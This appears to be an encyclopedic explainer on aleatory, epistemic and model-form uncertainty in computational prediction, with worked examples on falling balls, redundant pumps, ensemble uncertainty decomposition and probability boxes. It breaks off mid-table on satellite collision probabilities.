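# Aleatory, epistemic and model-form uncertainty in computational prediction

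## What kinds of uncertainty does a computer prediction carry?

Engineers and scientists use computer models to predict how real systems will behave, often in conditions nobody has observed. A model might predict how far a beam will bend under a new load, or how hot a component will get in a fire. It consists of equations, which a program usually solves only approximately. The prediction can be wrong because the world itself varies from one occasion to the next, which specialists call aleatory uncertainty (from the Latin for dice). It can also be wrong because someone had to guess at a number that nobody has measured well. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge). Finally, the equations may leave out something that matters, and doubt about them is called model-form uncertainty.

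Uncertainty quantification is the field that tries to measure these uncertainties. Oberkampf (2007), in *Predictive Capability in Computational Science and Engineering*, cites nuclear reactor safety and the underground storage of nuclear waste as areas where analysts classify every source of uncertainty as aleatory or epistemic before they run the model. The same concern arises in computer science, where a mathematical proof that a controller or an AI system will behave safely depends on a model of its surroundings. That model can be wrong in much the same ways as a model of a beam.

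### Where a prediction can go wrong

Write a prediction as

y = f(x, θ).

Here y is the quantity being predicted, x describes the situation, and θ (theta) stands for the parameters, which are the numbers in the equations that someone has to set or estimate. The equations, written f, turn x and θ into y.

The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a standard American reference, gives a simple example. Someone wants to know how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres, but the only tower is 60 metres high. The simplest model assumes that the ball accelerates at a constant rate g, which gives a fall time of √(2h/g) from height h. Here h is the x of the general formula and g is the θ. Suppose we know only that g lies between 8 and 12 metres per second per second. The predicted time for 100 metres is then between 4.1 and 5.0 seconds.

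That spread comes from an unknown parameter, g. Timing real drops from lower heights narrows it. Engineers call it calibration when they fit parameters to observations in this way. The stopwatch adds scatter of about 0.1 seconds in the council's example, so a few drops will not determine g exactly.

Inputs also vary. Nobody releases a ball in quite the same way twice, and an initial downward speed of half a metre per second shortens a 100-metre fall by about 0.05 seconds. Even a perfect model with the exact value of g would have to predict a range of fall times, because the release varies.

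The calculation itself also adds uncertainty. Most models have no simple formula like the square root above, so a program has to advance the system in small steps. If it moves the ball every tenth of a second, using the ball's speed at the start of each step, the computed time for the 100-metre fall is about 0.05 seconds too long. Halving the step roughly halves this error, which engineers call discretisation error. *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) describes it as often the largest of the numerical errors, ahead of rounding and of stopping an iterative calculation early.

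Errors from coding mistakes are harder to estimate. A programmer who types 9.18 instead of 9.81 makes the computed fall 0.15 seconds too long, and the output still looks normal. Roy and Oberkampf note that the mistakes left in a program are unknown by definition, because people generally remove the ones they find.

Even if all of that were correct, the prediction could still be wrong, because f includes gravity but not air resistance. Leaving out air resistance hardly matters for a bowling ball at these speeds, but it would matter for a basketball.

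An error, in this vocabulary, is an actual difference between prediction and reality, while uncertainty is the condition of not knowing how large that difference is. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, writes the total error of a simulation as an approximate sum:

e_total ≈ e_struct + e_param + e_num.

The structural term covers missing or wrong physics, the parameter term covers values of θ that differ from the true ones, and the numerical term covers steps, grids and solvers. Smyl warns that modelers cannot always separate these terms in practice. For example, if air slows the ball a little in the test drops, calibration will return a value of g that is a little too low, and part of the structural error will end up in the parameter.

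### Variability, ignorance and missing equations

Aleatory uncertainty is variability that an analyst treats as irreducible within a given analysis. Roy and Oberkampf give the example of a factory that makes parts nominally 0.5 metres long, with actual lengths that vary slightly from part to part. Measuring enough parts can show how the lengths are distributed, but it does not reduce the variation. Only a change to the manufacturing process or to quality control would do that.

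Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which more information could in principle reduce. Suppose the inspector has measured only three parts. The lengths still vary, and on top of that the inspector now has a poor idea of how they vary. Roy and Oberkampf treat this as a mixture of both kinds. The ignorance in it can be large. Even if the inspector may assume that the lengths follow the familiar bell curve, three measurements leave its true width anywhere from about half to about six times the width they suggest, at the usual 95 percent confidence. A thousand measurements would settle the width to within about 5 percent, and what remained would be almost purely aleatory. (Where the line between the two falls depends partly on the question and on the analyst's choice of model.)

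The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty matters even when both are expressed as probabilities. The National Research Council illustrates this with a stockpile of weapons. In one version, the factory produces duds at random, at a rate of one in ten. In the other, the design relies on speculative science that has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, in which case no weapon works. Any single weapon has a 10 percent chance of failure in both versions. The chance that two weapons both fail is 1 percent if duds are random, but 10 percent if the science is in doubt, and it stays at 10 percent for the entire stockpile. Reporting only the figure of 0.1 therefore hides what the stockpile's owner most needs to know, which is how likely the weapons are to fail together.

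Model-form uncertainty is uncertainty about how far the structure of a model's equations departs from the real system. *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (Portone, White and Hart, 2025) applies the term both when the right mathematical form is unknown and when it cannot be written using the model's quantities, for instance because the behaviour depends on detail finer than the model resolves.

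Most engineers classify model-form uncertainty as epistemic because the missing physics is a fact about the world that someone could learn and add to the model. Roy and Oberkampf do so explicitly. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) does the same for machine-learning models, where the corresponding problem is that the true relationship lies outside the family of functions the model can represent.

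Model-form uncertainty is still worth discussing separately from parameter uncertainty. An unknown parameter has a symbol in the equations and, usually, a true value to search for. In the bowling-ball model, the true g lies between 8 and 12, and a search of that range will come close to it, but no value of g represents the air resistance that the model leaves out. Portone and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a process follows 1 + x + 0.1(x² + x³) and a modeller assumes a straight line, c₀ + c₁x. Even with both coefficients at their true value of 1, the line gives 3 at x = 2 while the process gives 4.2, because the line has no terms for x² and x³.

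Oberkampf's notation also has no place for uncertainty about the model itself. He writes a prediction as y = f(x_a, x_e), where x_a lists every aleatory quantity and x_e every epistemic one. His slides give "model form uncertainty" as another name for epistemic uncertainty, but the model, f, is in neither list. An analyst could vary every listed quantity and still leave the model unchanged.

The modeller can add air resistance to the model. The council does this in a later chapter, *Model Validation and Prediction*, with a drag term and a new parameter, a friction coefficient between 0.2 and 2.0. This turns uncertainty about the model's form into uncertainty about a parameter, which calibration can handle. But the new term assumes that one coefficient applies to every ball at every speed, and experience suggests that friction depends on both the ball's speed and its smoothness. Every such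 change leaves some uncertainty about the model's form, though it may be too small to matter.

Not all parameters have true values. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025) point out in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* that some inputs serve only to tune the model and have no counterpart in nature. For these, it makes sense to look for every setting that reproduces the observations acceptably. Such inputs still differ from a process missing from the model, because the analyst can at least adjust them.

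Goldstein and colleagues also separate the things a modeller omits because they are too complicated from "features that we do not know that we should include". A modeller can often estimate the effect of a deliberate simplification by running a more elaborate version a few times, but can't do this for a process that nobody has thought of. Assumptions about a system's surroundings seem especially prone to such unrecognised omissions. Roy and Oberkampf's examples of model-form uncertainty that is difficult to identify include assumptions about whether the environment will be normal, abnormal or hostile, and about whether someone will damage or misuse the system.

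A minority of writers prefer not to call model-form uncertainty epistemic. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) reserves that word for uncertainty about quantities inside the frame of an analysis, and calls doubt about the frame (its variables, categories and class of models) ontological uncertainty. The dispute is mostly about labels, but the two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. More data and better fitting help with quantities inside the frame. For doubt about the frame, the paper recommends adversarial review, a wider set of scenarios, and pre-mortems, in which a team imagines that the project has failed and works out why.

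The terminology is also inconsistent in other ways. The National Research Council's glossary treats "model discrepancy", "model inadequacy" and "structural error" as synonyms. *Nonparametric Stochastic Subspaces via the Bootstrap Method for Characterizing Model Error* (2025) groups "structural uncertainty" with them, under model error. Machine-learning researchers often use "model uncertainty" for all epistemic uncertainty, including uncertainty about parameters. It helps to distinguish model discrepancy from model-form uncertainty. Model discrepancy, usually written δ(x), is the difference between reality and the model's output at its best parameter values. Model-form uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about how wrong the structure of the equations is.

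### Densities, cumulative distributions and intervals

To calculate with these uncertainties, analysts usually represent them with a probability density, a curve drawn over the possible values of a quantity. The area under the curve between two values is the probability that the quantity falls between them. Suppose the factory's parts follow a bell curve centred on 500 millimetres with a standard deviation, the usual measure of width, of 1 millimetre. The area between 499 and 501 millimetres is then about 0.68, so about two-thirds of the parts fall in that range.

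A cumulative distribution contains the same information in another form. For each length, it gives the probability that a part is that long or shorter. For these parts it is 0.16 at 499 millimetres, 0.50 at 500 and 0.84 at 501, and it rises from 0 to 1. Engineers like it because they can check a requirement directly. If a beam must bend less than 5 millimetres with probability 0.95, they check that the curve for its bending has reached 0.95 at 5 millimetres. Analysts can also draw the curve from very little data without assuming a shape. Three measurements give a staircase of three steps, each a third high.

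An interval specifies only a lower and an upper limit. If we write that g lies between 8 and 12, we claim that the true value is in that range, but nothing about which part of the range is more likely. A uniform probability density over the same range is a stronger claim because it puts exactly half of the probability below 10.

Roy and Oberkampf assign a precise distribution to aleatory quantities and an interval to epistemic ones, including numerical error and model form. When a quantity has both kinds of uncertainty, such as the length of a part estimated from three measurements, they use a distribution whose parameters are intervals, for example a bell curve centred somewhere between 499 and 501 millimetres. This gives a family of cumulative distributions, one for each possible centre. Bayesian statisticians use a probability density for epistemic uncertainty too, and interpret it as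 a degree of belief.

### Verification and validation

People who build simulations check them in two separate ways. The first, verification, is checking that the program solves the equations correctly. Programmers verify the code by running it on test problems whose exact answers they know. Verifying a particular solution can involve shrinking the time step to see how much the answer changes. The council acknowledges that passing many tests does not prove that a complex code has no errors.

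Validation checks the model's predictions against measurements of the real system. In the bowling-ball example, g is calibrated on drops from 10 to 50 metres, and the model then predicts a 60-metre drop well. The 60-metre drop counts as a test because nobody used it in the fitting. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also requires that test data be kept out of the fitting. A model with enough adjustable parameters can match the data it was fitted to and still have the wrong physics.

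It is much less clear what this success implies for 100 metres. A model's validation domain is the range of conditions in which someone has compared it with measurements, and here that domain ends at the top of the tower. The council therefore objects to calling any model simply "validated", and says a proper statement names the quantity, the accuracy and the range of conditions.

"Verification" has a different meaning in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish properties of programs and machines. There, verifying a system means proving that it meets a specification relative to a model. This is far stronger than testing. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes a sound proof as covering every execution that the model admits. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety of autonomous systems, draws the same contrast with tests,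 which cover only the scenarios somebody ran, and adds that a proof's guarantee is only as good as the model. Neither sense of verification involves measuring the world. The two can overlap, as when Imbert and Ardourel (2022), in *Formal Verification, Scientific Code, and the Epistemological Heterogeneity of Computational Science*, consider formal proof as a way of finding errors in scientific programs.

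How much this matters depends on what the model describes. When the task is to check a proof inside a formal system, the system's rules define the relevant world, and according to *Reality Is the Final Verifier* the gap between model and reality can nearly close. A chip is harder, because the proof is about a description of the circuit and not the physical object that the factory makes. A machine that moves among people is harder still. Suppose engineers prove that a delivery robot never hits anyone. Their safety specification, the formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, rules out any contact. Their environment model, the mathematical description of the surroundings, assumes that pedestrians move at up to 2 metres per second. The proof covers every path a pedestrian could take within that limit, including paths no tester would think of, but it does not cover a jogger who moves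 faster. Rechecking the proof would not reveal this omission, so someone has to measure how fast people move.

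## Is the line between randomness and ignorance a fact or a modelling choice?

Whether more information could reduce an uncertainty depends on who is asking and what they can measure. For engineering risk analysis, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, define an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory if not. Because the label describes an analysis, two competent analysts with different instruments or equations can label the same quantity differently without either being wrong. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend the labels on practical grounds, because the labels show an analyst which uncertainties further work could reduce.

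### A die, a machined part and an earthquake

A die roll is the standard example of chance, but Haußmann and colleagues point out that it is deterministic given enough microscopic information and counts as random only in models that leave that information out. Someone who filmed the throw at high speed and measured the die's spin might predict the result correctly more than one time in six. For that person, part of the uncertainty is epistemic, while for the players at the table all of it is aleatory.

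Uncertainty can change from aleatory to epistemic while the odds stay the same. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter from an American panel's review of earthquake hazard studies, gives the example of a coin. Before the flip, the uncertainty about heads or tails is aleatory. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, which side is up is already settled, so the uncertainty is epistemic. A rational person should accept the same bets at both moments.

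Whether uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic also depends on the question being asked. In the factory whose parts vary around 500 millimetres, the best prediction for the length of the next part off the line is still a bell curve, so the uncertainty is aleatory. For a part already on the bench, the prediction may start as the same bell curve, but the uncertainty is epistemic because measuring the part with callipers replaces the curve with a single number.

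Safety analysts often have to make a decision about a particular part using statistics for parts of that type. *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, 2012) examines this problem for nuclear power stations. In a conventional risk assessment, a component's failure probability means the fraction that would fail in a large imagined population of equivalent components. A station's operator, however, has particular welds, each with its own history and cracks.

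Unwin and colleagues tested whether labelling an input aleatory or epistemic affects what a decision-maker learns. Their model calculates the pressure at which a corroded weld between two different metals will rupture. Its equations are largely deterministic, so the uncertainty enters through the inputs. An outer loop draws a value for each epistemic input, and an inner loop holds those values fixed while it draws the aleatory inputs many times. The team then moved inputs from one loop to the other and compared the results.

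The labels make no difference if an analyst pools every calculated pressure, but they make a large difference if the decision-maker asks how uncertain the average rupture pressure is. The average is a single number with no spread if every input is in the inner loop, whereas if every input is in the outer loop, each "average" comes from a single draw and the spread is as wide as it can be. Unwin and colleagues concluded, from what they describe as a limited analysis, that the insights from such a study are unlikely, in general, to hold if the inputs are relabelled.

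The National Academies panel found the same difficulty in earthquake studies. One analyst may assume that earthquakes strike at random places in a region at a steady average rate, while another may model individual faults, each with an uncertain position, orientation and state of stress. In the eastern United States geologists know little about such faults, so both analysts arrive at about the same average hazard. But the second reports much more epistemic uncertainty, because they treat scatter that the first attributes to chance as ignorance about faults. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* describes the distinction more generally as a decision about where to stop refining.

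### Where the choice runs out

Radioactive decay is a harder case for this view. According to Haußmann and colleagues, the randomness of a decay in standard quantum mechanics is a matter of physical law, and no richer model makes it predictable. The theory contains no hidden variables to measure. Some rival interpretations do, but under the best-known of these, no one can learn enough about the variables to predict the decay. Unwin and colleagues make the same exception when they write that irreducibility is a practical matter "at least outside the quantum domain".

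The aleatory category includes both uncertainty that nobody can reduce and uncertainty that a particular analyst has no plan to reduce. The first kind matters little in most engineering work, because variation in part lengths, wind loads and material strength has causes that someone could trace further, given enough time and money.

Some engineers hold a more general version of the opposing view. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer. In their example, a structure fails when the load on it exceeds its resistance. The resistance has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed, the probability of failure is 0.0027, which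 reflects variability alone. An engineer who has only estimated the means and standard deviations is also uncertain about this probability. It would be about 0.010 if the true mean resistance were 45, and about 0.0006 if it were 55.

This view is partly right, because the strengths of different columns varied before anyone modelled them and would still vary whatever labels analysts used. But that variation belongs to a population of columns. A column that is already standing has one strength at a given time, and an engineer can learn something about it by testing a sample of its concrete.

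The two positions are compatible because the line between randomness and ignorance is a modelling choice only in a limited sense. The analyst has to specify which population the question is about, which quantities to record and which further observations to count as possible. After those choices, the amount of scatter that remains is a fact, and the analyst's estimate of it can be wrong.

### Two devices and a shared flaw

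Even if the label is partly a choice, dropping it and reporting only probabilities can do harm when several events are involved, though not for a single bet on a coin. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on each other, and that an analyst who misjudges the character of the uncertainty may overlook the dependence. This dependence made the stockpile of possibly dud weapons so different from a stockpile with random duds, and it also affects the most common safety measure in engineering, installing a spare.

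Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps and needs only one of them. Each fails on demand with a mean probability of 0.01. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the design has a flaw. With the flaw, each pump fails independently with probability 0.1, and without it neither fails. Each pump still has a mean failure probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, ten times higher than before.

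The general rule is short. Let p be the failure probability that both pumps share, and suppose that they fail independently once p is fixed. Then

P(both fail) = (mean of p)² + variance of p.

When p is known to be 0.01, its variance is zero and only the first term, 0.0001, remains. The possible flaw gives p a variance of 0.0009, which raises the total to 0.001. The gap is larger with a third pump. The probability that all three fail is one in a million if failures are independent, but one in ten thousand with the possible flaw.

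Shared uncertainty can reduce the chance of at least one failure. Suppose a pump has to work on ten occasions. If its failures are independent with probability 0.01 each time, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6 percent. If the possible design flaw is the only cause of failure, the chance is 6.5 percent, because the failures are concentrated in the 10 percent of cases where the design is bad.

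These results arise because one unknown affects several failures together, not because the unknown is labelled "epistemic". If the flaw varied at random from batch to batch and both pumps came from the same batch, the arithmetic would be identical. Epistemic uncertainties often have this shared effect, since a mistake about a design applies to every copy of it.

The labels also affect any summary based on percentiles. An analyst who regards the pump's failures as pure chance reports a failure probability of 0.01 at every percentile. An analyst who allows for the flaw reports a median of 0, because the design is probably sound, and a 95th percentile of 0.1. The mean is 0.01 in both reports. The National Academies panel objected to basing decisions on the median or other percentiles of earthquake hazard because they depend on an essentially arbitrary choice of model.

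The mean is the right basis for a decision if the estimate is unlikely to change during the life of the project, but the panel did not conclude that it is always enough. If new research raises the estimated hazard above a legal limit after a plant has been built, the owner may have to pay for expensive alterations, while a lower estimate would save much less. It can therefore be worth building more cautiously at the start. So uncertainty that later research may resolve can matter even when only one structure is at stake.

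### How machine learning divides the uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers, who usually write "aleatoric", have turned the distinction into a formula. They often train several neural networks on the same task from different random starting points, a collection called an ensemble. Each network predicts a mean and a variance. The total variance of the combined prediction is then

total variance = average predicted variance + variance of the predicted means.

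Suppose three networks predict tomorrow's temperature as 10, 12 and 14 degrees, each with a variance of 1. The average predicted variance is 1 and the variance of the three means is about 2.7, so the total is about 3.7. Researchers usually call the average predicted variance aleatoric and the variance of the means epistemic. The idea is that with enough data the networks would agree, and only the weather's own variability would remain.

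The formula is an identity, but its terms can be mislabelled when the model form is wrong. The earlier process, 1 + x + 0.1(x² + x³), has no randomness. If every model in an ensemble is a straight line with a constant variance, and each is given unlimited exact measurements spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 2, they will all converge to the same line, approximately 0.77 + 1.56x, and the "epistemic" term will fall to zero. The line still differs from the curve, and the best constant variance is the mean squared difference, about 0.014. The ensemble's predictions therefore include noise with a standard deviation of 0.12, although the process has none. More data of the same kind will not reduce this noise, but adding x² and x³ terms to the models will remove it.

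The same thing can happen with models flexible enough to represent the truth. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble of neural networks on artificial data with exactly known noise. Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the true curve completed more than seven full oscillations, with almost no noise. The training procedure favoured smooth functions, so the networks missed much of this pattern. They missed it in similar ways, so their disagreement stayed low and the error appeared in the aleatoric term. A user who trusted this classification would have concluded that the region was noisy and that more work on it was pointless, even though the error arose because the networks had not learned the curve.

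Jiménez and colleagues conclude that such estimates are "fundamentally incomplete", because an ensemble's spread cannot include a bias that its members share. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) accepts part of this and gives its own impossibility theorem, under which a model that meets a condition called epistemic calibration cannot express bias through its spread. "Calibration" here means the reliability of the stated uncertainty, not the fitting of parameters. The paper still argues that users can trust such estimates locally when the condition holds. This helps only users who can check the condition where the prediction will be used.

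Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on how each data point is described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two groups of data points that overlap when each point has only one measurement. In the region of overlap, more data points cannot determine which group a new point belongs to. Adding a second measurement to each point separates the groups and removes that uncertainty.

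Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, formalized this kind of difficulty as a theorem, using a very small example. A hidden switch is on or off with equal probability. All the training data come from condition A, where each observation is a coin flip independent of the switch. The prediction concerns condition B, where the outcome is the position of the switch. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is the amount of information the hidden fact would provide about the outcome. Here it is one bit, which is all the uncertainty in the outcome. A million more observations from condition A would not reduce it, but a single observation from condition B would remove it.

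The uncertainty in Young's example is entirely epistemic by the field's usual measure but not by its usual definition, which requires that more training data reduce the uncertainty. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both in every case. The proposed remedy is to call an uncertainty reducible relative to a permitted way of collecting data. This is close to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's position, but it replaces the modeller's foresight with an explicit list of possible observations. There is also no sharp boundary between this extreme case and ordinary ones. If one training example in a thousand came from condition B, more data would eventually resolve the uncertainty, but a few hundred examples would probably contain nothing useful.

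*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) suggests that researchers need more distinctions than these two labels provide. It finds four different mathematical quantities called "aleatoric", including the randomness of the training data and the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data. These can differ because a model's probabilities need not match the process that generated its data. The paper recommends starting from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the loss the decision-maker expects even after choosing the best available action, and its reducible part is the amount by which new data is expected to lower that loss. This approach requires specifying at the start which new data are allowed, though the calculation still relies on a model that may be wrong.

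### Molecules without noise

Real data usually contain noise, so it is hard to tell how much of a learned variance reflects that noise and how much reflects the model's mistakes. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati, 2026) studies a case where the true noise is zero. Its networks predict the energy of a molecule from the positions of its atoms. The correct answers come from quantum-chemistry calculations, and a given method assigns one definite energy to each arrangement of atoms. All of a network's error is therefore reducible in principle, with more data or a better model.

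The team trained ensembles of ten networks, each of which predicted an energy and a variance. It trained some ensembles only on 5,000 highly accurate energies. It trained others first on 50,000 approximate energies, which took less computation to produce, and then on the accurate ones. The team repeated the experiment on five divisions of the data. It tested the networks on molecules in the training data, on molecules absent from it, and on atomic arrangements with higher energies than any in the training data for the same molecule.

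The networks learned a positive variance even though there was no noise to learn. That alone proves little, because the training method requires a variance above zero. How the variance changed is more informative. On the training data it remained somewhat larger than the actual squared errors. As the networks fitted those data more closely, the variance shrank, and it also shrank for new molecules, where the errors had not fallen. Tolloso and colleagues measured the average gap between squared error and predicted variance as a multiple of the predicted variance. For the "aleatoric" term in the networks with preliminary training, this reached about 80 on unfamiliar molecules and about 200 on high-energy arrangements after 100 further passes through the accurate data. For networks without preliminary training, it was about 14 and 70 after 300 passes. (These figures describe the end of training.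 The team's rule for choosing which version of each network to keep usually stopped much earlier, after one to three passes in the first case.)

In a further test, the researchers used each ensemble to select 500 of 2,500 new high-energy arrangements, then supplied it with their accurate energies. Selecting the arrangements with the highest "aleatoric" variance reduced later errors more than selecting at random did, which should not have happened if that variance measured irreducible noise. For ensembles with preliminary training, the advantage was modest, at roughly 2.3 to 2.5 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom whichever uncertainty term guided the selection, compared with an initial error of about 59 thousandths. Tolloso and colleagues suggest that the "aleatoric" term behaves like an estimate of how hard each case was to fit during training.

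This explanation also fits the artificial data of Jiménez and colleagues, where the aleatoric term was too large. Their networks fitted part of the training data badly, and the learned variance was high there. The molecular networks fitted their training data well, so the learned variance was low, even for new molecules that they predicted poorly.

### Uncertainty that a question can remove

According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, "the model" usually means the theory and the simulation of the detector to a physicist, and the trained network to a machine-learning researcher. Epistemic uncertainty in machine learning has therefore usually meant uncertainty about the network's parameters.

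Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, argue that limiting epistemic uncertainty to a model's parameters is too narrow for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A user may ask for a post announcing a research job without giving its length, tone or audience. The suitable answer is then uncertain, and the model can find out what this user wants by asking, but not by being retrained on more text. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore propose to call an uncertainty epistemic if any available experiment can reduce it, and they count a clarifying question or a document search as an experiment.

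They measure the reducible part by comparing the uncertainty about the answer before and after the extra information:

reducible uncertainty = uncertainty given the request − average uncertainty given the request and a clarification.

Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, each with one definite answer. The uncertainty is one bit before the user clarifies and zero afterwards, so all of it is reducible. If the user instead asks for a random choice between heads and tails, clarification doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that an earlier research team calculated the same difference between uncertainty before and after clarification for ambiguous questions, but called it aleatoric because the ambiguity was in the data, even though the team also recommended that the system ask the user to clarify.

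The proposal is an argument about how to design such systems, supported by a reinterpretation of existing methods. Its main practical appeal is that it connects each uncertainty to something the system could do about it, whereas many current methods are used only to decide whether to withhold an answer. The calculation needs a list of possible clarifications with a probability for each, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the language model itself can generate them. If the model never generates what the user means, the calculated uncertainty will leave it out.

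## Should ignorance be written as a probability or as a range?

Analysts who agree that a quantity is poorly known can still disagree about how to represent that. Bayesians write a probability density that expresses their degree of belief, while the risk analyst Scott Ferson and several engineers, including William Oberkampf, prefer to give only an interval. The choice can change the answer a great deal when data are scarce.

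Probabilistic methods still predominate in practice, according to *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026), which started from about 370 publications. *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, 2025) notes that structural engineers often call failure probabilities "nominal" because they depend on a model and on the available observations. On that reading, a calculated probability of 1 in 10,000 need not match the share of bridges that actually fail.

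### Ten unknown numbers

If an analyst knows only that each of ten quantities lies between 0 and 1, interval analysis shows only that their sum lies between 0 and 10. Helton, Johnson and colleagues (2008) state in *Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* that if the inputs have no uncertainty structure inside their ranges, the result has none either.

Another analyst gives each quantity a uniform distribution and treats the ten as independent. The sum now has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of √(10/12), or about 0.91. It lies between 3.2 and 6.8 with a probability of about 95 percent, and the chance that it exceeds 8 is about 0.0003.

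Nobody has measured anything new, so this precision comes entirely from the assumptions. It comes mainly from assuming independence, because high values of some quantities then tend to offset low values of others. If all ten rose and fell together because of one unknown cause, each would still have a uniform distribution, but the standard deviation of the sum would be 2.9 and the chance of exceeding 8 would be 0.2.

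Ferson objects to this practice in an email exchange published as *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Kaizer, 2020). He estimates that about half of risk analysts would add two ranges in this way, and he questions whether not knowing how quantities depend on each other justifies assuming they are independent. He accepts a distribution for some kinds of ignorance, such as the error of a noisy sensor, which averaging repeated readings reduces. But he thinks much epistemic uncertainty is bias of unknown size and direction, which averaging does not remove.

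Ullrika Sahlin, another participant, gave the opposing answer. She would use relative frequencies for aleatory uncertainty and subjective probabilities for epistemic uncertainty, and would make the subjective probabilities imprecise if the assessment came with caveats. Ferson also reports that the Bayesian statistician Tony O'Hagan sometimes denies that anyone ever knows only the bounds. O'Hagan has a point, because someone who can say that a load averages between 90 and 110 usually has a reason, and that reason often makes the middle of the range more believable than the ends. A reason for treating ten such beliefs as independent is much harder to find. However, Bayesian theory does not require independence, and an analyst who suspects a common cause can include it in the model.

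### From a range to a probability box

Most engineering problems contain both random inputs and unknown constants. Analysts who want to keep the two apart use nested sampling, the two-loop calculation that Unwin and colleagues applied to corroded welds:

1. In the outer loop, choose a value for every unknown constant from within its interval.
2. In the inner loop, hold those values fixed, draw the random inputs many times and run the model for each draw.
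3. Arrange the results as a cumulative distribution, and record the statistic of interest, such as the fraction of results above a limit.
4. Return to the outer loop with new constants, and repeat until the choices cover the intervals well.
5. Report the lowest and highest values of the statistic, and draw the lower and upper edges of the whole family of curves.

The two edges form a probability box, or p-box, which gives each event a range of probabilities.

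For example, a structure can bear a load of 130, and the load varies from day to day with a normal distribution. The standard deviation is 10, and the mean is an unknown constant between 90 and 110. If the mean is 90, the limit is four standard deviations above it, and the load exceeds the limit with a probability of about 0.00003. If the mean is 110, the limit is only two standard deviations above it, and the probability is about 0.023. The probability of exceeding the limit is therefore a range from 0.00003 to 0.023. The p-box contains a similar range at every other load. The probability that the load is at most 100, for instance, ranges from 0.16 for a mean of 110 to 0.84 for a mean of 90.

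A Bayesian can use the same two loops and then average over the outer one. If every mean between 90 and 110 is equally believable, the average probability of exceeding the limit is 0.0042. This single number is easier to use than a range, but it is less than a fifth of the upper bound.

The outer loop needs more care than it usually gets, because its purpose is to find extremes. Crespo, Giesy and Kenny, in *A Unifying Framework to Uncertainty Quantification of Polynomial Systems*, warn that nested sampling takes so much computation that analysts often use too few outer samples and report a range that is too narrow. The highest of ten random choices of the mean load will average only 108.2, which gives an upper probability of about 0.015. Here the analyst can try both ends of the interval, but with many unknowns the extremes are harder to find. For the sum of ten quantities, a million random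 draws would typically produce a maximum of about 8.9, although the true upper bound is 10. Some analysts replace the outer loop with a search for the worst case, but a search can stop at a local peak and also understate the range. Crespo and colleagues instead calculate guaranteed bounds for polynomial models with a moderate number of uncertain inputs.

They also point out that a p-box is a poor description of an unknown constant. Let a vary uniformly between 0 and 1, and let e be a constant somewhere in the same range. The probability that a + e exceeds 1.5 lies between 0 and 0.5, while a uniform distribution for e gives 1/8. The variance of the sum is 1/12 whatever e is, because a constant adds no scatter. A p-box for e loses this information because it also allows e to change from run to run, and the variance could then be as high as 1/3 even if a and e are independent.

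A p-box covers only the quantities included in the calculation, though engineers can widen it to allow for error in the equations.

### Satellites and false confidence

The distributions in these examples were invented, so a Bayesian could blame whoever invented them. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) argues that probability causes problems even when it comes from real measurements, using the example of two objects passing close to each other in orbit.

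Tracking stations estimate how far apart the objects will pass. The estimate has a random error, which analysts usually treat as normal in the two dimensions of the plane at right angles to the relative motion. The objects collide if the true distance is less than their combined radius R. If the estimated miss distance is zero and the error has standard deviation S in each direction, the usual calculation gives

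probability of collision = 1 − exp(−R²/2S²).

For a combined radius of 10 metres, the results are as follows.

| Tracking error, S | Estimated miss of 0 m | Estimated miss of 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.39 | 0.00001 |
| 35 m | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| 100 m | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

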